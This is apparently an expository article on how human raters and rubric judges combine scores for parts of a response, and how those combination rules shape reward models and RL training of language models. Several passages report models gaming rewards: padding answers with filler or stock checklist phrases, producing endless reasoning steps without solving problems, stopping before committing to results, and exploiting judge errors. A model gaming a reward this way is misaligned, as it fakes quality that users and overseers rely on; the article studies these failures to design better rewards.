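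Noise can also make the minimum rule look as if it gives weight to attributes other than the worst. Suppose accuracy is 2 and clarity rises from 3 to 4. Under the minimum rule, the judgment should stay at 2 because accuracy is still the worst attribute. Now suppose the rater misjudges each attribute independently by one point, up or down with equal probability. With clarity at 3, the lower of the two perceived scores is 1, 1, 2 or 3, which averages 1.75. With clarity at 4, it is 1, 1, 3 or 3, which averages 2. Better clarity now raises the average judgment, although the rater uses only the lower perceived score each time.

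### Lessons from peer review

Scientific conferences have collected the same kind of data as annotation projects, on a large scale and from experts. Reviewers score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) studied 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an artificial intelligence conference. Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and overall.

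Instead of assuming a weighted sum, Noothigattu and colleagues assumed only that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion never gets a lower overall score. Sums, averages and minimums of a fixed list of criteria all satisfy this condition. They then looked for the single function f that minimizes the total error:

Total error = sum over all reviews of |overall score − f(criteria scores)|

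Technical quality and significance had large, roughly linear effects. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes. For example, very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it. A weighted sum could not have captured this pattern, because it gives a one-point increase in a criterion the same effect at every level.

These results don't show how much a strength can offset a serious failure. To plot the function, the researchers varied two criteria at a time and kept the other three at their most common scores, so the results describe papers that were typical in most respects. The same reviewer also gave all the scores for a paper, so halo effects could have influenced them.

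The method can also hide rules that only a minority of reviewers follow. Minimizing absolute errors produces a median, so if three reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores and overall scores of 3, 7 and 7, the best fit is 7. A strict reviewer's objection to mediocre writing would disappear from the fitted function unless at least half of the reviewers shared it. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this method partly because it stops reviewers from shifting the result by exaggerating, which helps in making fair decisions but not in finding out how individuals judge.

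The IJCAI reviewers had written too few reviews to estimate a separate function for each reviewer. The most common number of reviews was seven, and only seven of the 1,725 reviewers had written nine or more. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, does give each reviewer a separate function in its formal model.

Fitting a function to each group of raters isn't a substitute for fitting one to each rater. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), in which people evaluated the quality of reviews, fitted one function for all evaluators and separate functions for different types of evaluator. The average error was about 0.46 in both cases. The types may well combine criteria in similar ways, but individuals within each type could still differ.

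Annotation guidelines may not reveal the rule that raters use, because raters don't always follow them. The organizers of the AAAI 2013 conference wanted to favor "exciting but imperfect" papers over safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and the instructions for a strong accept required a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, many reviewers ignored these instructions.

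### A design that could tell the rules apart

Researchers who write the responses themselves can avoid most of these problems. For each of a large number of questions, they could write eight versions of an answer by combining three changes:

- One sentence is either true or false.
- The other sentences are either ordinary or excellent, with the same number of sentences in both cases.
- The answer either includes two extra sentences that are true but only mildly useful, or it doesn't.

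Crossing the planted error with the quality of the other sentences makes the two independent and ensures that many answers are good in one way and bad in another. The extra sentences change the number of parts, which we need in order to tell whether raters add the parts or average them. In this table, a weak answer is dull but contains no errors.

| Rule | Better sentences around an error | Extra sentences in a strong answer | Extra sentences in a weak answer |
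|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Help as much as in a sound answer | Raise the judgment | Raise the judgment |
| Average with constant weights | Help as much as in a sound answer | Lower it | Raise it |
| Average with extra weight on the worst part | Help less | Lower it | Raise it |
| Minimum | Don't help | Lower it | Don't change it |
| Cut-off, then sum | Don't help | Raise it | Raise it |

Each rater should see only one version of each answer and give only an overall judgment. A separate group should rate the sentences one at a time, to check that the extra sentences are mildly useful and the excellent ones are better. Because this group never sees the full answers, an overall impression can't influence its ratings. The two groups may have different tastes, so researchers should rely mainly on the planted changes and use the separate ratings as a check. Some raters should also know which sentence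 is false, as in the test proposed for Response A. Comparisons of differences, like those Birnbaum used with adjectives, could rule out uneven use of the scale.

The analysis should then estimate the effects for each rater before combining any results. The sample sizes below use the earlier example with two attributes and assume that the rule accounts for 24% of the variance in a rater's scores. Detecting the minimum rule with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 95 ratings from one person. If a rater instead gives the worse attribute three times the weight of the better one, detecting that rule would take about 300.

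In Broukhim and colleagues' study, reading and rating a pair of responses took 79 seconds on average. At that speed, 95 ratings would take about an hour and 300 a little over three hours, which is feasible for short answers but not for long research reports. Fewer ratings could be enough, because the reliability of 0.24 counts stable differences between raters as noise and because planted changes can be larger than the differences between ordinary responses.

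If half of the answers contain a planted error, raters will soon start looking for errors, and a false statement will no longer seem unusual. Researchers could plant errors in only one answer in ten, which is closer to normal conditions, but each rater would have to judge several times as many answers.

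## What does a reward model learn from raters who do not add?

A reward model can predict most of raters' judgments on ordinary responses without matching the rule they use. The mismatch matters more once developers use the reward model to train a language model, because training favors the highest-scoring responses, including kinds that raters rarely saw.

### One score can represent many rules

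A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer produces one number, a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute from the text. One of those features could be the lower of the response's accuracy and helpfulness. A large enough network can therefore represent the average rule, the minimum rule, or any other rule that gives each response a fixed value.

A single scale can reproduce a person's preferences among a finite number of options as long as those preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (Tversky, 1969, *Intransitivity of Preferences*). Sums, averages, minimums and even lexicographic rules all produce transitive preferences.

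The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter because it also fixes how often raters should choose each response. If 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, both reward gaps are 0.8, so the formula predicts that 83% will prefer A to C. If the true figure is 70%, the model can still rank the three responses correctly but will get some of the percentages wrong.

### When the model adds and the raters don't

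Multi-attribute reward models have less freedom, since they score a response on several attributes and then combine the scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM, as based on summing.

In the earlier example, raters report the lower of two scores from 1 to 5. If those scores are for accuracy and helpfulness, the best-fitting sum is half the accuracy score plus half the helpfulness score, minus 0.8.

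| Accuracy, helpfulness | Raters' score | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5, 2 | 2 | 2.7 |

The fitted model ties an accurate but useless response, (5, 1), with a decent one, (3, 3). It also prefers (5, 2) to (3, 3), so training could raise the reward from 2.2 to 2.7 while the raters' score falls from 3 to 2. More data wouldn't help, because no weighted sum can rank (3, 3) above both (5, 1) and (1, 5). The first ranking requires more weight on helpfulness than on accuracy, and the second requires the opposite.

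Transforming the scores before adding them solves most of the problem. If each score s becomes −10^(−s), then (5, 1) totals about −0.1 and (3, 3) totals −0.002, so (3, 3) ranks higher. One low score outweighs all the higher ones, so this sum gives the same ranking as the minimum rule except when the minimum rule produces a tie, as with (5, 1) and (1, 1).

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to combine scores from ten AI judges, each of which rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variance in overall scores, a linear regression 54.4%, a sum of curves (one per judge) 57.5%, and a neural network 57.8%. Only the network could let the effect of one quality depend on another, and it explained just 0.3 percentage points more of the variance than the sum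 of curves.

That isn't good evidence that people add. The overall scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO, with one chosen at random for each response. The scores therefore mix whatever rules the characters follow. A sum of curves can also closely approximate a strict rule, as the example shows.

Even a network that could represent the raters' rule needs data that distinguish that rule from a sum. In the same example, raters prefer the response with the lower total in only about 4% of their choices, or about 1,600 out of 40,000. Attributes of real responses tend to go together, so there are fewer such choices in practice, and pairs where one response combines great strengths with a serious flaw are rarer still. Getting those pairs wrong barely lowers the network's overall accuracy, but a language model trained against it may learn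 to produce responses with that combination.

### Scores for segments

Some developers want a reward for each segment of a response, because they can't tell from a single final score which sentence earned it. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (2024) goes as far as dividing the reward among individual tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. But raters still judge the whole response, so developers have to choose a rule for how the smaller scores combine into that judgment.

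Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new segment wherever a language model is uncertain about the next token, which gives pieces roughly the size of a phrase. They fit the reward model assuming that raters compare the average segment scores of two responses. They chose the average after looking at their data, and say the choice should depend on the task and dataset. In one of their examples, about the longest-lived trees, the preferred answer names bristlecone pines and the rejected one talks generally about climate and genes, but a rater who adds segment scores could easily make the same choice.

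Yin and colleagues average the segment scores when they fit the reward model to raters' choices, but they maximize the sum when they train the language model. Choices based on averages don't determine where zero is on the score scale, and moving zero can change which response has the higher sum. Suppose one response has two segments worth 2 each and another has four worth 1 each. Both sum to 4. Adding 1 to every segment score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, but the sums become 6 and 8, so the second response now scores higher.

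| Change to every segment score | Averages | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Add 1 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 8 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The averages differ by 1 in every row, so all three versions fit the raters' choices equally well. But the longer response has the higher sum in one version and the lower sum in another.

Yin and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting the typical score for a segment at that position in a response, and then divide by the typical spread. An extra segment therefore raises the total roughly when it is better than a typical segment at that position. If a rater averages, the segment raises their judgment only when it is better than the rest of the same response. A fairly good segment in an excellent response could therefore raise the reward but lower the rater's judgment.

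Researchers also commonly assume that people sum when they compare clips of behavior instead of text. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Someone who compares total points can prefer a different clip from someone who judges the quality of the driver's decisions. If a reward model is trained on the wrong assumption about how people compare clips, it will learn the wrong rewards from their choices.

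### What training rewards under each rule

Suppose a response has four sentences worth 4, 3, 1 and −2. The table shows the reward after various edits.

| Edit | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Add a sentence worth 1 | 7 | 1.4 | −2 |
| Cut the sentence worth 1 | 5 | 1.67 | −2 |
| Improve the best sentence from 4 to 5 | 7 | 1.75 | −2 |
| Correct the error, from −2 to 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 1 |
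| Cut the error | 8 | 2.67 | 1 |

A reward model that adds up the values of sentences gives a higher reward for every new sentence with positive value. Adding three sentences worth 1 each raises the reward as much as correcting the error. If filler is easier to produce than a correction, the language model may learn to add filler instead of correcting the error.

If the reward is an average, cutting any sentence worth less than the mean raises it, until only the sentence worth 4 remains. If the average also includes a neutral initial impression with a weight of 1, the best version keeps the sentences worth 4 and 3, for a reward of 2.33, compared with 2 for the best sentence alone.

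If the reward is the minimum of the parts' scores, it rises only when the worst part improves. Once the worst sentence is as good as the next-worst, both have to improve before the reward rises again. But cutting the worst sentence also raises the reward, so a minimum over segments can shrink a response to a single sentence. If the parts are attributes instead, cutting useful sentences lowers completeness, which may then become the lowest score.

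*Stop Summation* (2025) describes how summing scores can go wrong in training. A language model was trained to solve problems using a score for each step. When the credit for a step was the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, the model learned to produce only steps of thinking, without solving the problem, because such steps had high scores and more of them raised the total. The paper instead gives each step the lowest score among that step and all later ones, so extra steps can't push the credit above the range of a single score. In the paper's example, this made every step of a faulty solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step.

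*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found something similar in an AI agent that edits videos. The agent received one reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, and another for the result. When the weight on the habits reward stayed fixed, that reward kept rising late in training while the reward for results fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Phasing out the habits reward partway through training brought the average score on three types of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding results alone.

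In both cases the scores came from judgments of individual steps, not from raters' overall verdicts. But a reward model that had learned from overall verdicts to add up the parts of a response would create the same incentive.

### Features that models like and people don't

A reward model can also have the right kind of rule but the wrong weights. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to increase one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared reward models' preferences with people's, using 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgments per pair.

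On average, the features correlated +0.36 with the reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed in over 50% of cases involving jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of those involving list formatting, which people liked too.

The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time; for list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon in ordinary responses may come with real expertise, though, so a reward model can learn to score jargon highly when people preferred the expertise. The rewritten pairs separate jargon from expertise, but as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, isolating a feature may also make people notice it more.

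The result for vagueness is what we would expect if people average and reward models add. The many broad claims in a vague response can have a higher total value than the few informative claims in a specific one, but a lower average. However, people may consider vague claims worthless, in which case they would make the same choice by adding.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new pairs in which the rejected response had more of an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers had decided in advance which response should lose, which can overcorrect the models. Developers could use similar rewriting to create the missing pairs that set a serious flaw against great strengths, but people would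 need to judge them because the better response isn't obvious.

### Preferences that go in circles

Some choices don't fit any fixed score. Suppose a rater cares most about accuracy but doesn't trust small differences in it. If two responses differ by 2 or more points in accuracy, the rater picks the more accurate one. Otherwise, the rater goes by style. Here are three new responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Style |
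|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

If raters prefer response B to A and C to B for style, but A to C for accuracy, a reward model would need r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C) to match all three preferences, which is impossible. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred in any pair.

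The result is worse if nobody compares A with C, because the model then ranks C first and A last, although the rater would choose A over C. This could happen if developers mostly compare responses of similar quality. In each comparison, the rater would accept a small loss of accuracy for better style, and the losses would add up.

The InstructGPT instructions for the final evaluation come close to this rule because they put truthfulness first, except in some cases where the difference is small.

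Tversky used an example of the same form, in which an employer prefers the more intelligent job applicant unless the test scores are close, and then prefers the more experienced one. He tested the idea with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, and students saw the chances only as sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 students, he selected eight whose first choices suggested a cycle, and each of them judged every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

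Six of the eight students made majority choices that formed cycles. One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighboring gambles, but chose the $5 gamble over the $4 one only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants and told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. None of the students he tested realized that their choices formed cycles.

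Psychologists still disagree about how common such cycles are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence of them in individuals. Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes and that very few show the kind of cycle that one non-additive rule predicts. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications in *Violations of transitive preference*. A model that allows cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants whose choices they could predict. These experiments used gambles designed to produce cycles, so they are weak evidence of how often cycles occur in ordinary ratings.

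Raters can produce cycles even when they consider every attribute. Tversky also describes people who compare options one attribute at a time, weigh each difference and add up the results. Suppose a difference in accuracy counts as its square and each point of style counts as 0.75. B then beats A by 1.5 to 1, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 4 to 3. Tversky expected people to compare this way when options are shown attribute by attribute, and to total each option separately when options are shown one at a time. If so, forms that ask raters to compare two responses on each attribute may produce more cycles. Rating each response separately can't produce cycles, because each response gets its own number.

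### Consistent raters, inconsistent majorities

A group can also have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent. This can happen when three raters agree on the value of every sentence, but one adds the values, one averages them and one goes by the worst sentence.

| Response | Sentence values | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 3.67 | 1 |
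| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Raters prefer D to E, E to F, and F to D, each by two votes to one. No reward model can reproduce all three majorities, although one could perfectly represent each rater's preferences separately.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, if raters' rankings are partly random and no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. But with only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle, and one cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm.

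### Models that allow cycles

Zhang and colleagues replace the single score with a set of numbers for each response. In the simplest version, we can picture each response as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. The score for one response against another is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second:

s(i over j) = sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

If A points to 0°, C to 120° and B to 240°, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each with a score of 0.87. The function σ turns each score into a probability of about 70%. With more dimensions, the method can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses.

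Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they built from existing ratings by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. Their model predicted all the choices correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the result shows that their model can represent cyclic preferences, not that raters have them.

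A model made only of such arrows can have trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an ordinary reward score to the cyclic part. On the RewardBench 2 test, the Llama 3.1 8B version of this combined model scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley-Terry and 70.08% for the purely cyclic model. The gain is small, but the test mostly measures whether a model can pick out a correct answer, so cycles have little chance to affect the score.

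The extra flexibility can also favor long answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a language model trained with cyclic preferences beat a reference model 45.6% of the time, against 42.1% for one trained with Bradley-Terry scores. But its answers averaged 2,498 tokens, compared with 2,136 for the Bradley-Terry model, and after correcting for length, its win rate was lower, at 36.1% against 40.0%.

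When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response to train toward. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a language model to win comparisons against a competing model. Liu and colleagues show that when no response beats all the others, the best strategy is to vary the answer. If the margins between A, B and C are equal, that means giving each a third of the time. A developer who cares most about accuracy might prefer to give A every time, even though the rater chose B over it.

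## How should scores for the parts be combined into a reward?

Developers who build a reward from a rubric have to choose how to combine the scores. A judge, usually another language model, checks the response against each criterion, and a formula turns the results into one number. A reward model fitted to raters' verdicts instead learns its combination rule from the data, and its developers may never find out what that rule is.

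The usual formula is a normalized weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a total below 0 counts as 0. Each prompt's rubric is a fixed list, so adding and averaging again give the same ranking.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has ten criteria with equal weights. One criterion is that the response says when the baby needs urgent care. The other nine are minor, such as a reminder about fluids. A response that meets only the nine minor criteria scores 0.9, while one that covers urgent care and four minor points scores 0.5. If the weight of urgent care is tripled, the first response still scores higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.58. The second response scores higher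 only if urgent care has more than five times the weight of a minor point.

The sum also ignores how hard each criterion is. If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is:

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

With ten equally weighted criteria, raising the probability of meeting any one of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward, whether that criterion requires clinical judgment or only a stock phrase. Training can therefore raise the reward most easily by teaching the model the stock phrases.

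### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. Each question had a rubric of about 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum. The researchers then evaluated the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, using two scores. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

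Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three training runs and with a model twice the size, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers also became about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including that the referral shouldn't be buried in the text.

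The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. That drop was no larger than the change from paraphrasing an answer, which was about one point.

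### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it:

Group score: gₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k

Reward: R = (W₁g₁ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ)

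qᵢ is 1 if the response has a desirable feature or avoids a fault, whichever criterion i describes. Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, ignoring minus signs. Each group has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole description.

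Grouping changes what the model gains by improving on one criterion. If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the gain per unit of pᵢ is:

Weighted sum: wᵢ / total weight

Grouped: (Wₖ / total weight) × product of the other probabilities in the group

Suppose a rubric has 20 equal criteria, four of which form a group. If the scores are summed, raising the probability of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.005 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same improvement to a criterion in the group adds only 0.0025 if the model meets each of the other three half the time, but 0.0146 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore adds little reward for an isolated stock phrase and much more for the last missing piece of a nearly complete group.

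The table shows the 4B model's results on the two measures after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
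| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with smaller weight changes, recovered none of it.

But partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results don't show that a strict rule works best. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 also did about as well. None of the methods that helped scores each small criterion separately and adds up the results. When the judge gives a single score, it combines the criteria itself, and we know no more about its rule than about a human rater's.

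### Is the sum really to blame?

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model helped, but with the weighted sum it worked mainly by preventing learning. At the strongest setting, the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. If appropriateness matters most, ProRubric with a moderate penalty is a much better compromise than ProRubric without one.

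The wording of the rubric matters too. When scores were summed, adding one criterion to every checklist (that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user) raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. The gain was nearly as large as the gain from grouping, although the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

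The best medical results came from a simpler method, training the model to imitate answers that were each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. This gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and a coverage of about 35. Rubric scores can evidently help select good answers, even though maximizing them does damage. However, the imitation model did worse on tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

Language models scored both appropriateness and coverage, so the study doesn't directly show how clinicians would rate the answers. On existing HealthBench responses, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in a similar order but scored ProRubric slightly below plain grouping (20.3 against 22.4). Under the sum, appropriateness fell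 by only 8.2 points when scored by a third judge, from the same family as the judge used in training. The judges' scores all show that the sum did harm, but they differ on how much and on which alternative is best.

ProRubric also only partly solves the original problem, because it still adds up the groups' scores. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, and their appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model's answers. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

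### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even a developer who wants a plain sum may not get one. Many judges give each criterion a continuous score based on how confident they are that the response meets it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score for responses that meet it and its average score for those that don't:

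Δ = average score if met − average score if not met

Suppose three criteria have equal weights but gains of 20, 5 and 5. A response that meets only the first will usually beat one that meets the other two, because the judge is more decisive about the first criterion.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct labels. With the judge Mistral-7B, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors.

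Their solution is to clip extreme scores:

h = min(c₊, max(c₋, d))

Here d is the judge's score, and c₋ and c₊ are the medians of the low and high scores in the current group of responses. Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. Training with clipped scores raised the result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for training with unclipped scores.

These ranking tests count the response that meets more criteria as the better one. They show that clipping makes the sum reflect the number of criteria met more accurately, but they can't show whether adding the scores is the right way to combine them. Clipping does prevent one very confident verdict from making up for several failures.

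### Gates on essential criteria

A gate stops minor strengths from making up for an essential failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use gates to train a model that answers questions about images:

R = content gate × format gate × (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ)

The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below one half, or if two or more of them get only partial credit. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

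Across 15 benchmarks, the average score with the new reward was 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. The new reward also added criteria and rescaled their scores, so the gate may have contributed little to the gain.

A judge's mistakes affect the reward more with a gate than with a sum. Yu and colleagues' specially trained judge got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though the rubrics had about three criteria each. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes every essential criterion 86% of the time when there are three, but only 36% of the time when there are 20. In a sum of 20 equally weighted criteria, one such error lowers the reward by only 5%.

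Wrongly giving credit also matters, because training can teach a model to exploit these errors. The judge made this error in 18.0% of its checks on responses designed to fool it.

Some rewards limit the gate's effect by applying it to only part of the score. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, breaking a strict rule gives one dimension a penalty score, but the total is still a weighted average of all the dimensions.

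### Credit that depends on other criteria

Some criteria matter only if the response meets another one first. For example, a response shouldn't get much credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph and reduce the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites fail:

adjusted scoreᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites j of [aⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)λ]

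Here pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, aⱼ is the adjusted score of prerequisite j, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. A sum would include the full 0.9, while a hard gate would reduce it to 0. If accuracy were also 0.9, the adjusted score would be 0.83, close to the original.

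Lv and colleagues trained two models with each kind of reward and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with gradual reductions | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the sum on all three benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence here against strict gates, because only the strictness differed, while the graph, criteria and training stayed the same. Lv and colleagues think the gates removed valid credit when the judge made a mistake. On human-labeled cases, gradual reductions kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while hard gates kept 23%.

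HealthBench, one of the three benchmarks, computes scores as a weighted sum, which may put a model trained with hard gates at a disadvantage. But people also preferred responses from the model trained with gradual reductions over those from the model trained with a sum, in 72.9% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. These comparisons didn't include the hard-gated model.

Grouping helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but hard gates did harm here. This may be because the judge in that paper gave a single verdict on each group, so it had fewer chances to make a decisive mistake. The rubrics, training data and benchmarks also differed.

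Lv and colleagues got a little over half of the graph's improvement without using a graph. They wrote each criterion's prerequisites into its text and used an ordinary sum, and the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2.

### Partial credit for unfinished work

Designers of benchmarks for AI agents face the same choice when an agent completes only part of a task. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), which scores agents that edit PowerPoint presentations, describes the method used in an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2. An agent that fails any critical criterion scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the average of the secondary criteria.

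Gandhi and colleagues found that this rule often gave no credit for real progress, so they use a different one:

Score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

C is the average score on the critical criteria, and N is the average on the secondary ones. This table applies three rules to an invented task with two criteria of each kind.

| Critical criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Plain average | Gate, then average | PPT-EVAL |
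|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The plain average ranks the attempt with good finishing touches above the one that did all the essential work. The gate gives both 0. The PPT-EVAL rule ranks the essential work higher, which is more sensible, because secondary criteria can only lower the score and so can't make up for a critical failure. However, passing one critical criterion can still partly make up for failing another.

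To test the rubrics, annotators created attempts with different amounts of progress. The scores ranked the attempts much as the annotators expected, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The exact amount of partial credit was less reliable, since only 44% of attempts with "some progress" scored in the expected range. Gandhi and colleagues didn't score the same attempts with the gate, so the study doesn't show how much the new rule improved agreement.

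### A soft "and"

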